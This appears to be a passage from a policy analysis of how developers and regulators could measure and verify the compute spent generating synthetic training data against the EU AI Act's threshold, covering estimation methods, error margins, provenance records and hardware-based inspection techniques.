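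Another problem is that, according to Erben and colleagues, developers can't currently measure utilisation separately for two programs running on the same GPU. If one chip serves customers and generates training data at the same time, the developer gets a single combined figure. Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a model's design, but they accept that only the token method can separate one technique from another. The token method is therefore better for measuring generation, which is one of several activities on the same chips.

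### Margins of error

The Commission's 30 per cent margin applies to the whole estimate, so the larger generation's share of the total, the smaller the percentage error allowed in the generation figure. In the original version of the example, generation makes up 68 per cent of 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rest of the estimate is exact, the true figure for generation can be up to 44 per cent higher than the developer's and still be within the margin. For phi-4, where generation is about a fifth of the total, the true figure could be about two and a half times the estimate.

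A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin. The Commission relies on the developer's best judgement but expects the developer to document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty.

Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and compare their average with the threshold. Among 23 pairs of estimates of training compute, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates' product), but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. For estimates of 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10²⁴, so the model would exceed the EU's threshold only under the geometric mean.

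Averaging also makes less sense for generation than for training. If the chips did other work too, the hardware estimate is too high, and averaging carries half of that error (on a logarithmic scale) into the result. The hardware estimate is more useful here as a ceiling, and Erben and colleagues also describe it as a natural one.

#### The 20 per cent allowance

Erben and colleagues set their 20 per cent allowance for untracked operations by rounding up the 18 per cent difference that typically remains after averaging, reasoning that anything smaller cannot be distinguished from measurement error. But leaving out an activity always lowers the total, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it.

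The allowance could decide a case near the threshold:

| Activity | FLOP | Tracked in detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating rollouts | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Running a reference model | 6 × 10²³ | No |
| Total | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | |

The two untracked activities make up about 18 per cent of the total. The developer could leave them out and report 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although a full count would put the model over the threshold. If a regulator also allowed a 30 per cent error in the tracked part, the true total could be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the developer reported just under 10²⁵.

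Erben and colleagues reply that thresholds separate models by factors of ten, so errors of this size rarely matter.

A regulator could keep the allowance and withdraw it only where it affects the result. If the tracked compute is below 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, untracked work making up less than 20 per cent of the total can't bring that total to 10²⁵. If the tracked compute is above 10²⁵, the untracked work doesn't change the model's status. Only developers whose tracked compute falls between those two figures would need a full count.

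### Records for rejected and reused data

The compute behind each kept answer depends on how many answers the developer generates to get it. Erben and colleagues compare a developer that generates 10 answers and keeps the best with one that generates 100 and keeps the top 1 per cent. With the 400-billion-parameter teacher and answers of 8,000 tokens, each kept answer would take 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the first case and 6.4 × 10¹⁷ in the second. If the developer logs every token as the teacher generates it, this variation doesn't matter, because the total already includes the rejected answers.

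The developer has to keep the log from the start, because the finished dataset contains no record of rejected text. Suppose the developer in the example has only the 1 trillion kept tokens and remembers that its filter accepted between 5 and 15 per cent. The teacher could have generated anywhere from 6.7 to 20 trillion tokens, which puts the student's total between 9.2 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A provenance record kept with the dataset would serve the same purpose when a developer stores data for later runs or other models. It would list the models that produced the data, their active parameters, the dates of generation, and the total input and output tokens. Anyone who later trained on the dataset could calculate the generation compute from this record.

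The record has to cover every stage of production. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model drafts 2 trillion tokens, and two years later a 30-billion-parameter model reads the drafts and rewrites them at the same length. Drafting takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP and rewriting takes 2.4 × 10²³. A record covering only the second model would omit more than 60 per cent of the compute.

Older datasets often lack such records, so their owners will have to estimate the compute used. Casper and colleagues compare this to financial accounting, where companies estimate the fair value of assets that have no exact price. They suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish accepted methods, tolerable margins of error and templates for the paperwork. Without common methods, two companies could give very different figures for the same dataset.

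### Teachers of undisclosed size

A developer that buys text from another company's model has no access to the chips that run the model and usually doesn't know how many active parameters it has. But the developer knows how many tokens it bought, because the seller charges for them. If the usage record includes hidden reasoning tokens, the developer can count those too.

With the token count, the developer can calculate how large the teacher would have to be for the student to reach the EU's threshold. The student in the example uses 3.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its own training, which leaves 6.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the threshold. If the developer bought 500 billion tokens, the teacher would need about 6.2 trillion active parameters to use up that amount, so a rough idea of its size would be enough. If the developer bought 10 trillion tokens, the teacher would need only 308 billion active parameters,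 and the accuracy of the size estimate would matter a great deal.

Casper and colleagues would let developers use price for such estimates, and price can also roughly indicate the teacher's size. Suppose the seller charges $10 per million output tokens and an H100 rents for $2 an hour (both prices are invented). The $10 would pay for five hours on one chip. At 5 per cent utilisation, that chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, or 8.9 × 10¹¹ per token, which corresponds to 445 billion active parameters.

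This is an upper limit if the seller covers its costs, because the price also has to pay for staff and profit. The limit is loose, since the same price would imply about 180 billion active parameters at 2 per cent utilisation and 890 billion at 10 per cent. If the seller was losing money on every token to attract customers, even the higher figure could be too low.

Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges that MiniMax extracted from Claude. The earlier estimate of the compute used to generate them was 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, assuming 100 billion active parameters and 5,000 tokens per exchange. Deliberately high assumptions of 1 trillion active parameters and 100,000 tokens per exchange raise the estimate to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is still only about a quarter of the EU's threshold, so counting it would matter only for a model that was already close to the threshold.

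### What outsiders can check

All these estimates rely on information from the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adopts a distinction from nuclear inspection, where inspectors check separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. For generation, a correct declaration gives the right token count and model size for each job listed, and a complete declaration lists every job.

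A regulator can check whether reported compute is correct by comparing the token estimate with the hardware estimate. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They suggest basing a third estimate on energy use. But energy use indicates how long the chips ran, and converting that into FLOP requires a utilisation figure, as the hardware estimate does. These comparisons also can't expose a false account whose figures are consistent.

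An inspector with access to the teacher could test the acceptance rate directly by running the teacher on a random sample of the recorded prompts and applying the developer's filter. Generating ten answers of 8,000 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts would take 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the 400-billion-parameter teacher, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for the original job. If the developer declared that it kept half of the answers, but the filter kept only one in ten during the test, the declared total would probably be far too low.

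Completeness is harder to check. Cloud companies know which customers have rented tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network, and Erben and colleagues regard such a rental as evidence of a large training run. Generation doesn't need such a network, because each copy of the teacher can work alone. Erben and colleagues note that inference runs efficiently on smaller sites in many places, and *INTELLECT-2* showed, using volunteers' computers, that rollouts can too. Looking for large clusters may therefore reveal where a developer updated the weights but miss much of the generation. The EU would also need help from other governments, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe.

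Two other checks don't depend on finding the chips. A regulator could investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, though better data or training methods could also explain such results. Employees who know how the company made its datasets could report generation runs that it left out of its compute total, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them.

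#### Telling training from inference

Researchers have made progress in identifying what a chip is doing without seeing the model or its data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training.

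Accuracy fell when the researchers disguised training as other work. The classifier averaged 92 per cent on kinds of disguise it had not seen, but only about 43 per cent in the hardest case. The method also needs tamper-proof readings, because an operator that controls the software could otherwise send false ones.

An external sensor avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million samples a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because it is limited by memory speed and draws power in a distinctive pattern.

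The classifier also caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises tested. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 per cent, but adding a rule to detect the power dip during the update raised this to at least 98 per cent. All the recordings came from a single chip running models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Inspectors would need physical access to a data centre to use the probe there.

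Both methods detect weight updates, so they would correctly label a teacher model generating training data as inference, just like a model answering customers. They would help a regulator find undeclared training but wouldn't show what the inference was for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even the distinction between training and inference may fade as the two become more alike.

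A regulator could still use the labels to calculate an upper limit on generation compute. Suppose a company runs inference on 50,000 H100s for 94 days and bills customers for the work of 30,000 of them. At 5 per cent utilisation, the other 20,000 could have performed 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some of them may have run safety tests or served the company's own staff, so the regulator would have to ask for logs that account for that amount of compute.

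#### Verifying declared inference

Better hardware could make those logs more trustworthy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes chips that sign measurements of their work in a training run. Covering data generation would require the same of the chips that run the teacher model, wherever they are.

A nearer option is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can prove which program and model it ran. Ansari expects this to be ready for inference in about two to three years. The hardware exists, but none of the four providers he examined offers it through its model interface. He expects cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output to take roughly five to ten years. These are one researcher's ratings, although a second rater checked seven of the study's 20 mechanisms and agreed on five.

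Ansari also concludes that none of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Even a perfect proof would confirm only a declared job and would not show whether the developer had run others.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that monitoring inference in general requires inspectors to know about every copy of a model. It suggests using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. For a teacher model with private weights, this would keep all the generation in one place, where inspectors could compare the logs with the chips. It wouldn't work for a teacher whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could run a copy anywhere.
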